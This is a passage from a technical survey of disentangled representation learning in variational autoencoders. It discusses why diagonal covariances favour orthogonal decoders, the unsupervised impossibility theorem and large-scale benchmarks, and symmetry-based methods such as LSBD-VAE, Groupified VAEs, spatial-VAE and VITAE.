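| β-VAE, full covariance | 0.12 | 1.73 | 0.71 |
| Ordinary autoencoder | 0.09 | 1.62 | 0.71 |
| Random decoder | not reported | 1.86 | not reported |

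The full-covariance encoder can represent everything that the diagonal one can, yet it separated factors little better than an ordinary autoencoder, which is good evidence that the diagonal restriction matters. Among repeated runs of the same β-VAE on dSprites, those with more nearly orthogonal decoders also separated the factors better. On MNIST, however, the VAE's decoder was only about a quarter of the way from a random decoder to an orthogonal one. Its distance from orthogonality was 1.59, compared with 1.93 for the full-covariance model and 2.11 for a random decoder.

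Kumar and Poole (2020), in *On Implicit Regularization in β-VAEs*, extended the analysis to encoders whose precision matrix (the inverse of the covariance matrix) has other patterns of zeros. Allen then replaced the approximations with an exact condition. If a decoder with Gaussian noise of variance σ² produces the image d(z), the best covariance Σ for an image x satisfies

Σ⁻¹ = I + (1/βσ²) E[JᵀJ − (x − d(z))ᵀH]

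Here I is the identity matrix, J is the Jacobian, H contains the decoder's second derivatives, and E averages over the encoder's distribution for x. The off-diagonal entries of JᵀJ are zero when the columns of J are orthogonal. For a linear decoder, H is zero. With β = σ² = 1, the formula then gives the precisions of 10 and 2.

A diagonal Σ only requires the off-diagonal entries on the right to average to zero. That could happen because the Jacobian and the second derivatives cancel, or because positive values at some codes offset negative values at others. The condition also applies only where the encoder places its codes. Allen suggests these loopholes may be why VAEs disentangle so inconsistently, a question his earlier blog post, *Disentangling Disentanglement*, left open.

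The formula also suggests why a larger β helps. In a Gaussian VAE, multiplying the KL term by β has the same effect as assuming β times as much noise in the images. The encoder's distributions then widen and overlap more, so the condition constrains the decoder over larger regions. In the linear example, if the decoder is retrained for each β with σ² fixed at 1, the 45-degree turn raises the loss by 0.29β. This holds only up to β = 2, where the weaker axis collapses, leaving no second factor to separate.

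Because orthogonal effects are not the same as separate factors, Allen adds a definition to connect them. He calls a model disentangled if the distribution of its decoded images is a product of independent one-dimensional distributions, one for each axis. He proves that this holds exactly when the columns of the decoder's Jacobian are orthogonal and the strength of each axis depends only on the position along that axis.

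The second condition is strict, so Allen's theorem describes a more demanding kind of independence than most people have in mind when they look at a latent traversal. A large heart has a longer outline than a small one, so moving it by one pixel changes more of the image. The strength of a position axis therefore depends on the heart's size, and even the ideal code for the hearts, with one axis per factor, does not meet Allen's definition.

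Allen tested the mechanism on dSprites with ten latent axes and averaged the results over five runs. The separation scores and the diagonality of the derivative terms broadly increased with β when the covariances were diagonal, but showed no clear trend when they were full. He also lowered β from 1 to 0.001 during training and reports that this gave both sharp reconstructions and good separation.

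Bhowal, Soni and Rambhatla (2024), in *Why do Variational Autoencoders Really Promote Disentanglement?*, object to treating the decoder as locally linear, because realistic image generation depends on non-linearity. They model the decoder near each code as a matrix followed by a non-linear function. Training then favours orthogonal columns in the matrix, but the columns of the whole decoder need not be orthogonal. They also show that, for a given amount of damage from noise, orthogonal columns allow a lower KL term.

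This explains why a more realistic decoder would still favour certain axes, but those axes match the factors only if the factors follow the main directions or curves along which the data varies. Bhowal and colleagues report experiments that support this link. Their proof still assumes that each active axis has very little noise, and their alignment result requires the matrix to have distinct strengths, so two equally strong factors remain a problem.

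### Separated subspaces with tilted axes

When the strengths are equal or nearly equal, a model can separate two factors from everything else and still fail a latent traversal. The blog post *Disentanglement != Axis Alignment* gives an example, in which Hristov trained a β-VAE on images of a single ellipse that could take 32 horizontal and 32 vertical positions. Hristov then encoded all the images and plotted their codes on the two latent axes, out of eight, with the smallest average variances.

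The codes formed a square, like the true positions, but in ten runs with β = 1 the square was often rotated relative to the axes. In a model with a rotated square, stepping along either axis moved the ellipse diagonally, and moving the ellipse only horizontally or only vertically required stepping parallel to a side of the square. Such a model had a separated subspace, because a pair of axes carried the two coordinates without distorting them, but the individual axes were not aligned with the coordinates. Participants in user studies have also encountered position axes that move an object diagonally.

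With β = 10, the ten squares lined up with the axes more consistently. In another test, where only the colours of the object and the background varied, Hristov's example model had tilted axes after 100 passes through the training data, while a model trained for 300 passes had aligned ones. Allen also found that linear VAEs take longer to reach the aligned solution than to fit the data. A traversal may therefore look entangled only because training stopped too soon.

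Hristov suggests that applying PCA to the codes might be enough to correct the rotation. This should work when one factor produces more variance in the codes than the other, but it isn't reliable for positions that fill a square uniformly, because their variance is the same in every direction. A method based on statistical independence would do better. The horizontal and vertical coordinates of the square are independent, but two diagonal coordinates are not, because near a corner a high value of one limits how much the other can vary. The diagonal coordinates are still uncorrelated, so DIP-VAE's penalty on covariance doesn't distinguish between the two pairs, while the total correlation penalty of FactorVAE and the β-TCVAE does.

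Whether latent axes line up with factors matters for interpretation because people usually inspect one axis at a time. A pair of axes rotated relative to two factors contains the same information as an aligned pair, and a program that knows the angle can easily convert one into the other. But someone looking at traversals has to notice that the two axes belong together and work out the rotation from the pictures.

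### The impossibility theorem

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) that no method can overcome this kind of ambiguity for all possible data. Their theorem covers any prior under which two or more latent variables are independent and have a joint density. For every such prior, there are infinitely many invertible functions f such that f(z) has the same distribution as z, but almost everywhere each coordinate of f(z) depends on every coordinate of z.

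For a Gaussian prior, a rotation is enough. The proof extends this to other priors in four steps:

1. Replace each coordinate by its rank, that is, by the proportion of the prior that lies below it. The result is uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Convert each uniform value into the corresponding value of a standard normal distribution.
3. Apply a rotation or reflection that mixes all the coordinates, which leaves the joint distribution unchanged.
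4. Reverse the first two steps, which restores the original distribution.

Suppose a heart's horizontal and vertical positions are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The position (0.9, 0.5) converts to (1.28, 0) in standard normal units. Rotating this point by 45 degrees gives (0.91, 0.91), and converting back to the uniform scale gives the code (0.82, 0.82). If the heart moves straight up to (0.9, 0.7), the code becomes (0.70, 0.90). Both numbers change, although only the vertical position changed. Yet over the whole dataset, the two numbers in the code are also independent and uniform.

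A decoder that first reverses f and then draws the heart produces the same distribution of images as one that uses the original coordinates. No matter how many images someone sees, they can't tell from the images alone which pair of variables generated them. Any code a method learns must therefore be entangled with respect to at least one of the two pairs.

Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem may not surprise specialists. Research on independent component analysis, which tries to recover the independent sources of a mixed signal, had established a similar result for non-linear mixtures in 1999. The theorem's main novelty is the explicit construction of two codes that are completely entangled with each other. Mathieu and colleagues found that breaking the Gaussian prior's rotational symmetry could improve separation with little or no harm to the reconstructions. But the theorem's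 four-step construction works for any prior with independent coordinates, so no such prior can guarantee the right axes on its own.

The theorem leaves open whether disentanglement is possible on particular datasets. It shows that success requires inductive biases, which are assumptions or preferences that lead a method to choose one solution over others that fit equally well. The model's bias determines which code it learns, and the data must be structured so that this code is the right one.

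### Results from 12,000 models

To find out how well existing biases work in practice, Locatello and colleagues trained 12,600 models, covering every combination of six methods, seven datasets, six penalty strengths per method and 50 random seeds. The methods were the β-VAE, AnnealedVAE, FactorVAE, the β-TCVAE and both versions of DIP-VAE. The datasets were dSprites and three variants of it, 3D Shapes, and two sets of rendered or photographed objects, Cars3D and SmallNORB. All the models had ten latent axes and the same convolutional architecture, and the researchers used six scores to measure how well each model separated the factors.

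The methods' scores overlapped heavily, and none was consistently best. On average, the choice of objective explained 37 per cent of the variance in the scores, and the objective and penalty strength together explained 59 per cent. Locatello and colleagues attributed the remaining 41 per cent to the random seed, which determines chance elements of training such as the networks' initial weights. In many cases, differences between seeds were large enough for a model with a poor setting to outscore one with a good setting.

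This variation would matter less if researchers could recognise the good runs without labels. Locatello and colleagues compared the separation scores with four quantities that need no labels: the reconstruction error, the KL term, the full VAE objective and the estimated total correlation. They found some correlations, but none consistent enough to use for selecting models.

They then tested whether settings that worked on labelled data would transfer. In each trial, they picked the setting that scored best on one seed, trained a model with it on another seed, and compared that model to a randomly chosen one. The selected setting did at least as well in 80.7 per cent of trials when the dataset and the score stayed the same. This fell to 59.3 per cent on a different dataset and to 54.9 per cent when both the dataset and the score changed, only slightly better than a coin toss. Someone with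 unlabelled data is in one of the last two situations, and even with a good setting, they can't tell which of its 50 runs succeeded.

The study also found that stronger penalties generally made the sampled codes less dependent across axes, as intended, but the total correlation of the encoder's means, which researchers normally use as the representation, generally rose. The exception was DIP-VAE-I, which penalises the covariance of the means directly. Dependence can be low in the samples but high in the means when an axis has nearly collapsed. Its sampled values are almost pure noise and so almost independent of the other axes, while its tiny means may still closely follow another axis.

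Locatello and colleagues fixed the six penalty strengths in advance and did not search further, so some methods might have done better with other values. Every model also had an encoder with a diagonal covariance, so they all shared the mechanism that Rolínek and colleagues identified. The experiment therefore compared additions to that mechanism and can't show how much of the separation came from the mechanism itself. If it produced much of the separation in all six methods, that could help explain why the choice of method mattered so little.

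### Why the theorem and the mechanism are compatible

The theorem compares models by the images they generate, which makes a separated code and its entangled counterpart equal. The VAE training objective also depends on how closely a diagonal Gaussian can approximate the exact posterior, and this can differ between two models with identical likelihoods. In the linear example, this difference is the 0.29 nats. The diagonal covariance is therefore an inductive bias of the kind the theorem requires.

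This bias favours some axes over others, but whether those axes match the factors depends on the data. Consider images of two pixels that depend on two independent standard normal factors, a and b. Factor a raises the first pixel by 2 and the second by 1, and factor b raises the first by 1 and the second by 2. Each pixel again has noise of variance 1. If the latent axes are a and b, the posterior precision matrix is the same as before, with 6s on the diagonal and 4s off it. If the axes are instead proportional to a + b and a − b, their strengths are 3 and 1, and the matrix has no off-diagonal terms. The correct axes now incur the penalty of 0.29 nats, so training favours the sum and the difference over the factors that generated the data.

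Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021) ran a version of this experiment on images. *Demystifying Inductive Biases for (Beta-)VAE Based Architectures* argues that VAE-based methods exploit a convenient correlation structure in the standard datasets. They modified each image slightly to hide this structure without changing the factors. The leading VAE-based methods then failed to disentangle the data, while a non-VAE method performed as well as before. Good results on dSprites or 3D Shapes are therefore weak evidence that these methods will work on data without that structure.

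### What identifiability results assume

Later theoretical work avoids the impossibility theorem by ruling out some of the alternatives that the theorem constructs. Factors are identifiable if the data and the model's assumptions determine them, up to harmless changes such as reordering the axes. Allen's result for linear VAEs requires the true decoder to have distinct strengths and the trained model to match the data distribution. His non-linear version assumes that the true process and the trained decoder both meet his two conditions, that they produce the same distribution of images, and that the directions of variation can be told apart, which is the non-linear counterpart of having distinct strengths. Under these assumptions, the model recovers the independent components up to their order and sign.

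These components may not be the factors that a person has in mind. In the two-pixel example, Allen's linear theorem identifies the sum and the difference of a and b. He does not consider this a failure, because with Gaussian factors any rotation of a and b would have produced the same distribution of images, so the data cannot single them out. That is correct, but it does not help someone who wanted separate axes for a and b. If a and b were not Gaussian and there was no noise, linear independent component analysis could recover them, because no rotated pair would be independent. Theorems that assume non-Gaussian factors can therefore succeed where the diagonal covariance selects the wrong axes.

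Other results restrict the decoder or add information. According to Allen's review, Buchholz and colleagues proved in 2022 that factors are identifiable if the decoder preserves angles, but not if it only has orthogonal columns. The orthogonality that a diagonal covariance encourages is therefore not enough by itself, and Allen adds his condition on strengths as the further assumption. He also cites proofs by Brady and colleagues and by Lachapelle and colleagues for decoders that draw parts of an image separately and add them together. Such decoders suit scenes with several objects better than a single object that turns or changes colour, because both changes affect the same pixels.

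Other proofs use an additional observed variable, such as a class label or time index, and assume that the factors are independent once its value is known. The distribution of the factors changes with this variable, and many of the entangled alternatives can't reproduce all these changes at once.

A small amount of supervision can also help in practice. Locatello (2021), in *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning*, reports that labels for roughly 0.01 to 0.5 per cent of the data were enough to train and identify disentangled models on the seven datasets he studied, even when the labels were imprecise. For a dataset the size of dSprites, that is about 74 to 3,700 images. Pairs of related images can make the factors identifiable without labels for their values.

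## Defining transformations by their symmetry

Most of the training objectives discussed so far reward statistical independence between latent axes. Independence depends on how often different values occur together in a dataset, and it does not determine how a code changes when an object moves. On a screen whose left and right edges are joined, an object leaving one side reappears on the other, so its horizontal position is a point on a circle, given by an angle θ. Another angle φ gives its hue on the colour wheel. If θ and φ are independent and uniform across the images, so are θ and φ − θ, and a code made of either pair has zero total correlation. This is a simple case of the ambiguity behind the impossibility theorem. But moving the object changes both coordinates of the second code, even though the object's hue stays the same.

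Rewarding independence between latent variables can also penalise a good code. If a dataset contains mostly red objects on the left and mostly blue ones on the right, position and hue are correlated. FactorVAE then penalises a code that records each of them separately, even though an object can move without changing hue.

*Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos et al., 2018) proposed a definition of disentanglement based on what transformations do. *Disentangling by Subspace Diffusion* (Pfau, Higgins et al., 2020) describes this change in definition as replacing a product of distributions with a product of groups.

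### Groups, actions and equivariance

The running example in the 2018 paper is an object on a small grid that can step up, down, left or right and can change colour in steps around a hue wheel. If it steps over an edge, it reappears on the opposite side. The possible changes form a group, so combining any two gives another change in the set, every change has an inverse that undoes it, and one change, the identity, leaves everything as it is. The horizontal moves are a subgroup because combining or undoing them produces only horizontal moves. The vertical moves and the colour changes are subgroups too.

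The group G is the direct product of these three subgroups, so every transformation consists of exactly one horizontal move, one vertical move and one colour change, and their order does not matter.

An action is a rule that assigns each member of a group an effect on some set of things. "One step right" has an effect on the state of the grid, and it may also have a corresponding effect on the codes. An encoder is equivariant if transforming the object and then encoding its image gives the same code as encoding the original image and then transforming the code. If w is a state of the world, f(w) the code of its image and g a transformation, the condition is

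f(g · w) = g · f(w)

for every g and w. Higgins and colleagues call a code disentangled with respect to a decomposition G = G₁ × … × Gₙ if it meets three requirements:

1. G acts on the codes.
2. The map from states to codes is equivariant.
3. The code splits into parts Z₁, …, Zₙ such that each subgroup Gᵢ changes Zᵢ and leaves all the other parts alone.

The definition doesn't depend on how often each position or colour occurs. It allows a part to have several dimensions, and the parts don't have to line up with the latent axes. The tilted squares in Hristov's experiment, where a step along either axis moved the ellipse diagonally, would therefore count as disentangled (apart from what happens at the edges). The definition is more permissive than the usual requirement of one axis per factor, and a code can satisfy it without having any axis that a person could label.

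A stricter version of the definition requires the action on the codes to be linear, so that every transformation multiplies the code by a matrix. Higgins and colleagues expect this to help an agent predict the results of its actions, since a matrix is easier to learn than an arbitrary function.

### Two circles and a 4 by 4 matrix

For the object on the wrap-around screen, a linear code needs two numbers per angle:

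z = (cos θ, sin θ, cos φ, sin φ)

Moving the object by an angle α multiplies the first pair by a 2 by 2 rotation matrix, and turning the hue by β does the same to the second pair. Together they form the matrix

```
cos α   −sin α     0        0
sin α    cos α     0        0
  0        0     cos β   −sin β
  0        0     sin β    cos β
```

Suppose the object starts at θ = 0 with a red hue (φ = 0), so its code is (1, 0, 1, 0). Moving it a quarter of the way across the screen (α = 90 degrees) and turning the hue from red to green (β = 120 degrees) gives (0, 1, −0.5, 0.87). Because the upper right and lower left of the matrix are zeros, the move affects only the first two numbers and the hue change affects only the last two. If only the position changes, β is 0 and the lower right block becomes the identity, so the hue numbers stay the same. After a full trip across the screen, α is 360 degrees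 and the code returns to its starting value.

A single straight axis can't do this. Suppose a screen wraps around and its 64 positions are numbered from 0 to 63. Each of the first 63 steps to the right raises the code by 1, but the last step, from the right edge back to the left, lowers it by 63. The two edge positions are neighbours, but their codes are at opposite ends of the axis. The code could instead rise until halfway across and then fall, but positions in the left half would then share codes with positions in the right half.

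Requiring linearity makes the problem worse. In *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments*, Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat (2019) argued that a linear disentangled code for an object moving horizontally and vertically on a wrap-around plane needs four dimensions, although two coordinates are enough to specify its position. If the code has only one dimension per axis, a linear action can only multiply that dimension's value by a fixed number a at each step. The object returns to its starting position after N steps, so aᴺ must equal 1, and a must be 1 or −1. If a = 1, the code never changes. Their proof does not address a = −1, but in that case the code only alternates between two values, so it cannot distinguish more than two positions.

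Experiments with an ordinary disentangling model are consistent with this analysis. Higgins and colleagues trained the VAE with a rising capacity target on images of the grid, and it learned three axes proportional to the two coordinates and the colour. A step to the right adds a constant to the code, which is not a linear action, and the code no longer represents that opposite edges of the grid meet. When Caselles-Dupré and colleagues gave a similar model four axes for the moving object, it used only two, as expected, since two are enough to reconstruct every image.

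The circular code also changes how a person has to inspect a model. An ordinary latent traversal would vary cos θ while holding sin θ fixed, which moves the code off the circle to a point that corresponds to no position. A meaningful traversal varies the angle, which changes both axes together. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues made their traversals this way.

### What the definition excludes

If each subgroup acts on its own part of the code, the order in which they act can't matter. This rules out some factors that look separate, such as turns about the x and y axes. If an arrow points straight up, along the z axis, a quarter-turn about x tips it to point along −y, and a quarter-turn about y then leaves it there, because it lies along the axis of that turn. In the opposite order, the turn about y makes the arrow point along x, and the turn about x then has no effect, so the two results are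 90 degrees apart.

Higgins and colleagues therefore conclude that rotations about the three axes cannot be disentangled from one another, and that all rotations in three dimensions must share one part of the code. That part can still be separate from the part for colour, because turning an object and recolouring it gives the same result in either order. Under this definition, no model can provide a separate control for each axis of rotation, however well it is trained.

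Other changes do not belong to a group. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues give the example of an agent that eats an item, which it may be unable to undo. They also note that a second object on the plane breaks the symmetry whenever the agent comes close to it. Even dSprites fits poorly, because its shapes cannot move past the edge of the grid or go beyond the smallest and largest sizes. Wrapping the values around would make a group, but going from the largest heart to the smallest in one step is hardly a natural transformation.

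The definition also depends on the choice of subgroups. In the example with position and hue, one subgroup could be the hue changes and the other could be all changes that move the object by some angle and turn its hue by the same angle. Every combination of a position change and a hue change is still a unique product of one member from each subgroup. Relative to these subgroups, the code made of θ and φ − θ is perfectly disentangled, because the combined changes affect only θ and the hue changes affect only φ − θ. Higgins and colleagues recognise that a group may split in ways that mix colour with position, and they call the split into position and colour the natural one. They assume that someone supplies this split, and suggest that an agent might find it by acting in the world and observing what stays the same, but the paper offers no learning algorithm. The definition is more precise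 than the vague idea of a generative factor, but a person still has to decide which transformations count as separate.

### Still images and observed transitions

Caselles-Dupré and colleagues argue that acting in the world is necessary, as well as helpful, for learning an equivariant code. In one of their examples, an object can be red, green or blue, and an action changes its colour. Repeating the action gives red, green, blue and then red again in one world, but red, blue, green and then red again in another. The two worlds could produce identical collections of still images, so no method can tell from the images alone which colour follows red. But an equivariant code has to match what the action does, so a code that works for one world fails for the other. Their theorem extends this to any set of states that the actions could visit in more than one order. The remedy is to train on transitions,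 each consisting of an image, the action taken and the next image.

The argument is sound, but the theorem allows every reordering of the states, including ones where a single step moves an object halfway across the screen. Most physical transformations change an image gradually, and VAEs tend to give similar images similar codes. This is presumably why the models trained on still images arranged the positions in the right order. They failed to learn that opposite edges meet, which no still image shows if objects jump from one edge to the other.

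To learn the circular code, Caselles-Dupré and colleagues built Forward-VAE, which has four latent axes and one 4 by 4 matrix for each of the actions left, right, up and down. Besides the usual VAE terms, its loss contains the squared difference

(A z − z′)²

where z is the code of an image, A is the matrix for the action and z′ is the code of the next image. After training on 15,000 transitions, the learned matrices differed from ideal rotation matrices by a mean squared error of about 0.0001. The researchers had fixed some of the entries in advance so that each action could change only one pair of axes. When they let the model learn all 16 entries, the action was still linear, but the axes mixed horizontal and vertical position. Transitions taught the model how the codes move, while the separation came from the zeros that the researchers had put into the matrices.

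Caselles-Dupré and colleagues also tested whether the codes help a classifier identify which action connects two images. With enough data and a large enough classifier, it reached 100 per cent accuracy with every code they tried, including one from an ordinary autoencoder. The linear code had an advantage when the classifier was small, and the two-axis disentangled code did best when data was scarce. They describe the advantage as not very substantial and the results as preliminary.

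A model may not need action labels to learn symmetries. In *Linear Disentangled Representations and Unsupervised Action Estimation*, Painter, Hare and Prügel-Bennett (2020) trained a model that estimates which action took place, and they report that it learned four independent symmetries directly from pixels. They also found that standard VAEs generally do not learn linear disentangled representations unless researchers change the training objective.

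### LSBD-VAE

In *Quantifying and Learning Linear Symmetry-Based Disentanglement*, Tonnaer, Pérez Rey and colleagues (2020) asked how many labelled transformations are enough. Their model, LSBD-VAE, has a latent space built to match the group. For two circular factors, this space is a pair of circles. The encoder outputs a point in a plane for each factor, and the model rescales it to length 1 so that it lies on the circle. Noise then shifts the code along the circle instead of in all directions. The designers must know the group, its subgroups and the matrices that represent its action before training.

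Most of the training uses unlabelled images. For some pairs, the model also receives the transformation from the first image to the second, such as a 45-degree rotation, but not the orientation of either image. It encodes both images and applies the inverse transformation to the second code. If the encoder is equivariant, the two codes then match. The training loss penalises each code's distance from their average. To reconstruct each image, the model applies the appropriate matrix to that average and decodes the result.

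The same idea provides a score for finished models. Suppose that transformation gₙ turns a base image into image n, that zₙ is that image's code, and that ρ(gₙ) is the matrix for gₙ. The score is the spread of the codes after every transformation has been undone:

D = (1/N) Σₙ ‖ρ(gₙ)⁻¹ zₙ − M‖²

where M is the average of the undone codes. Zero is the best value. Consider an object at four orientations, a quarter-turn apart, with the codes (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Undoing the turns brings all four to (1, 0), so D is 0. If the encoder swaps the codes for the quarter-turn and the half-turn, the undone codes are (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1) and (1, 0), and D rises to 0.75. When the matrices are unknown, Tonnaer and colleagues use PCA to find the plane in which the codes vary as one factor changes. They then try rotations at different whole-number speeds and keep the lowest result.

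They tested the model on three sets of 4,096 images. Each set has two circular factors, with 64 values each. Square shows a white square that moves horizontally and vertically on a wrap-around screen. Arrow shows an arrow that turns and changes hue, and Airplane shows a 3D aeroplane that turns about a vertical axis and changes hue. The table gives scores averaged over ten training runs, and lower scores are better.

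| Model | Square | Arrow | Airplane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of six unsupervised VAEs | 0.634 | 1.013 | 1.289 |
| LSBD-VAE, no labels | 0.749 | 1.627 | 1.165 |
| LSBD-VAE, 256 labelled pairs | 0.104 | 1.475 | 0.153 |
| LSBD-VAE, 512 labelled pairs | 0.000 | 0.245 | 0.168 |
| LSBD-VAE, 768 labelled pairs | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.180 |
| LSBD-VAE, recorded paths | 0.005 | 0.016 | 0.185 |

Without labels, the circular latent space was worse than the best ordinary VAE on two of the three datasets. A latent space of the right shape is evidently not enough, because the encoder can still place the images around the circles in the wrong order or mix the factors. Adding a few hundred labelled pairs corrected this. For Arrow, the 768 pairs involve 37.5 per cent of the images, which is a lot for weak supervision, although each label describes only the change between two images.

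The recorded paths suit a robot or a simulated agent, which can record its own actions. The researchers generated 50 paths of 100 images each, in which each step changed one factor by a known amount. Counting repeats, the paths contain more images than the dataset itself, so the method makes labels easier to obtain rather than reducing their number.

Tonnaer and colleagues also used COIL-100, a set of photographs of 100 objects on a turntable. For this set, the model represented orientation on a circle and everything else on five ordinary axes, since no group of transformations turns one object into another. With all the rotations labelled, it scored 0.112, compared with 0.406 for the best unsupervised VAE. Moving around the circle with the other five axes fixed showed roughly the same object from different sides. A person could use this kind of control, though the generated objects often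 lacked a clear identity.

The comparison gives LSBD-VAE an advantage, as Tonnaer and colleagues partly acknowledge. The ordinary VAEs received no information about the group, and the score closely resembles LSBD-VAE's training loss. The researchers reproduced the rival Forward-VAE's success on its original environment, with a score of 0.012, but got no reasonable results from it on their own datasets.

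A low score does not guarantee readable axes either. *A Metric for Linear Symmetry-Based Disentanglement* (2020), an earlier version of the work, reports that the ideal code of two cosines and two sines scored almost zero even after a random linear transformation. Such a transformation generally makes every axis depend on both factors.

### Group-based VAEs without labels

Some researchers have tried to use group structure without observing any transformations. They can't specify what a transformation does, so they require the model's own transformations to behave like members of a group.

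*Commutative Lie Group VAE for Disentanglement Learning* (2021) does this for continuous groups (Lie groups). Each latent value tᵢ multiplies a learned matrix Aᵢ, and the decoder receives the matrix exponential of the sum, exp(t₁A₁ + t₂A₂ + …). For instance, if A₁ is the 2 by 2 matrix with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), exp(t₁A₁) is the rotation by the angle t₁. Training pushes the matrices to commute, so that A₁A₂ = A₂A₁. The exponential then splits into a product of separate transformations whose order doesn't matter. The paper claimed that this method, which doesn't penalize statistical dependence, achieved the best unsupervised disentanglement results of its time.

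Tao, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Building A Group-based Unsupervised Representation Disentanglement Framework*, instead added constraints to existing models, and called the results Groupified VAEs. Each latent value z goes to the decoder as sin(2πz/n) and cos(2πz/n), so it repeats after n steps. They set n to 10 in most tests. To apply a transformation to an image, the model encodes it, adds 1 to one latent value and decodes the result. Two extra losses compare images produced in this way:

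- The Abel loss, named after commutative or "abelian" groups, is the difference between changing axis i and then axis j and doing so in the opposite order.
- The order loss measures whether one step followed by n − 1 further steps on the same axis returns the original image.

Tao and colleagues trained 1,800 models, with and without these additions, on five datasets. On dSprites, the β-VAE's average DCI score, which measures how far each axis is tied to a single factor, doubled from 0.23 to 0.46 with the additions. Models that already penalised total correlation gained much less, with FactorVAE rising from 0.38 to 0.41 and the β-TCVAE from 0.35 to 0.36. Results also usually varied less between runs with the additions. On 3D Shapes, most scores improved, but some fell.

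In a separate test with the rising-target VAE on dSprites, the order loss alone raised the DCI score from 0.27 to 0.28, the Abel loss alone raised it to 0.34, and both together raised it to 0.38. Most of the benefit seems to come from the Abel loss, which makes the order of changes irrelevant. This fits dSprites, where position and size have no natural cycle.

Neither loss can identify the right factors. Suppose the code consists of θ and φ − θ. A step along the first axis moves the object and changes its hue, while a step along the second changes only the hue. These steps commute, and each returns to the start after n repetitions, so both losses are zero. Tao and colleagues say that their method does not solve the identifiability problem. They prove that low total correlation is necessary for one of their conditions, but not that it is sufficient, and they still rely on the older VAE objectives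 to find the factors.

Groups whose members don't commute are even harder to split. Pfau and colleagues wrote in 2020 that no one had yet found a general method for doing this without supervision. Their own method looks for separate directions in the geometry of the data, but Tao and colleagues note that it does not extend to new images and performs poorly on raw pixels.

Recent work leaves more of the code's layout to training. *Learning Group Actions In Disentangled Latent Image Representations* (2025) learns a transformation and the latent axes it should affect together, using a method that can be added to any encoder and decoder. *MIRROR* (2026) looks for symmetries in robot recordings that include the robot's actions. It first compresses each view of the workspace to 16 numbers, then maps these to a 64-dimensional code in which some coordinates rotate and others stay fixed. A separate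 encoder maps the actions to their own code. The designers still specify the group's matrices in advance, and the networks learn to map views and actions into a space where those matrices apply.

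## Supplying the transformation: built-in geometry and paired examples

A designer who knows that the objects in a dataset appear at random angles can build rotation into the decoder, so that one latent variable can only rotate the image. The designer can also train the model on pairs of images, using what they know about how the two images differ. LSBD-VAE combines elements of both approaches, using a circular latent space and labelled pairs.

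### A decoder that draws from coordinates

Biologists who image proteins with an electron microscope have this problem. The molecules lie at random angles, but the biologists want to know how their shapes differ. Bepler, Kelley and colleagues (2019), in *Explicitly disentangling image content from translation and rotation with spatial-VAE*, describe each image by a content code z, an angle θ and a shift Δx. Their model works as follows:

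1. The encoder outputs a mean and a variance for every axis of z, for θ and for the two coordinates of Δx. The model samples a value for each.
2. For each pixel, the model takes the coordinates x, measured from the centre of the image, and computes x′ = x R(θ) + Δx, where R(θ) is a 2 by 2 rotation matrix.
3. The decoder, a small network, receives x′ and z and outputs the distribution of the brightness at that pixel.
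4. After the model has done this for every pixel, training compares the result with the original image.

Suppose θ is 90 degrees and the shift is zero. To fill in the pixel at (0.5, 0), halfway from the centre to the right edge, the model gives the decoder the point (0, 0.5), halfway from the centre to the top. Whatever the unturned picture has at that point now appears on the right. The same happens at every other pixel, so the whole picture turns 90 degrees clockwise.

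The reconstruction term changes smoothly with θ and Δx, so training can adjust the encoder's estimates of them in the usual way. The objective is that of an ordinary VAE, without β or a penalty on total correlation. But the designer has to choose priors for the shift and the angle. A Gaussian prior on the angle penalises objects that are far from upright, which makes no sense if all angles are equally common. For such data, Bepler and colleagues removed the mean from the KL term, which leaves

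ln(s/σ) + σ²/(2s²) − ½

where s is the prior's standard deviation and σ is the encoder's. With s = π, specifying an angle to within 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) costs 2.95 nats at any angle. The ordinary formula would add another half a nat for an upside-down object.

The designer needs to know that the images differ by shifts and in-plane rotations, and roughly how large these are, though the estimate may not need to be accurate. On rotated and shifted MNIST digits, Bepler and colleagues got the same reconstruction error with a prior of 45 degrees and 1.4 pixels as with one of 180 degrees and 14 pixels. The method needs no labels for individual images, and nobody has to inspect a latent traversal to learn what θ does.

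To test the separation, they simulated 20,000 noisy images of a protein with one part that swings on a hinge, each showing the protein at a random angle. The spatial-VAE's single content axis correlated at 0.95 with the hinge position and 0.01 with the angle, while θ correlated at 0.01 with the hinge position and 0.92 with the angle. In an ordinary VAE with two axes, no correlation exceeded 0.09. The hinge was not built into the spatial-VAE, but once θ accounted for the angle, the hinge position was the only factor left and there was only one axis left to encode it. With several remaining factors and several content axes, z would be as hard to separate as any other VAE code.

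### Warping a finished picture

*Explicit Disentanglement of Appearance and Perspective in Generative Models* (Detlefsen and Hauberg, 2019) presents a related model, VITAE, that generates a picture and then transforms it. One part of the decoder turns an "appearance" latent code into the picture, and another turns a "perspective" latent code into the parameters of a transformation. A spatial transformer, a layer that resamples a picture on a turned, stretched or bent grid, then applies the transformation.

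In the better of two versions, the encoder reverses these steps. It infers the perspective, undoes the transformation on the input image, and then encodes the resulting image as appearance. Every transformation must therefore have an inverse. Detlefsen and Hauberg ensure this with the matrix exponential, so that negating the parameters inverts the transformation.

The designer chooses the class of transformations. The simpler class shifts, rotates, stretches and shears the whole image. The more flexible class divides the image into cells that move in different but connected ways, so it can also make a body thicker or a face wider. The table shows how well the latent codes predict the true factors, with higher scores being better. Scores can't be compared across columns because the researchers used a different predictor on dSprites.

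| Model | dSprites | MNIST, turned and shifted | Human bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| β-VAE | 0.18 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| DIP-VAE-II | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| VITAE, original image to both encoders | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| VITAE, straightened image to appearance encoder | 0.38 | 0.88 | 0.94 |

Straightening the image raised the score on all three datasets. On MNIST, where the digits were rotated by at most 20 degrees, it also gave the test images the highest likelihood. On dSprites, the better separation came with a lower likelihood than the plain VAE's (about −70 against −49).

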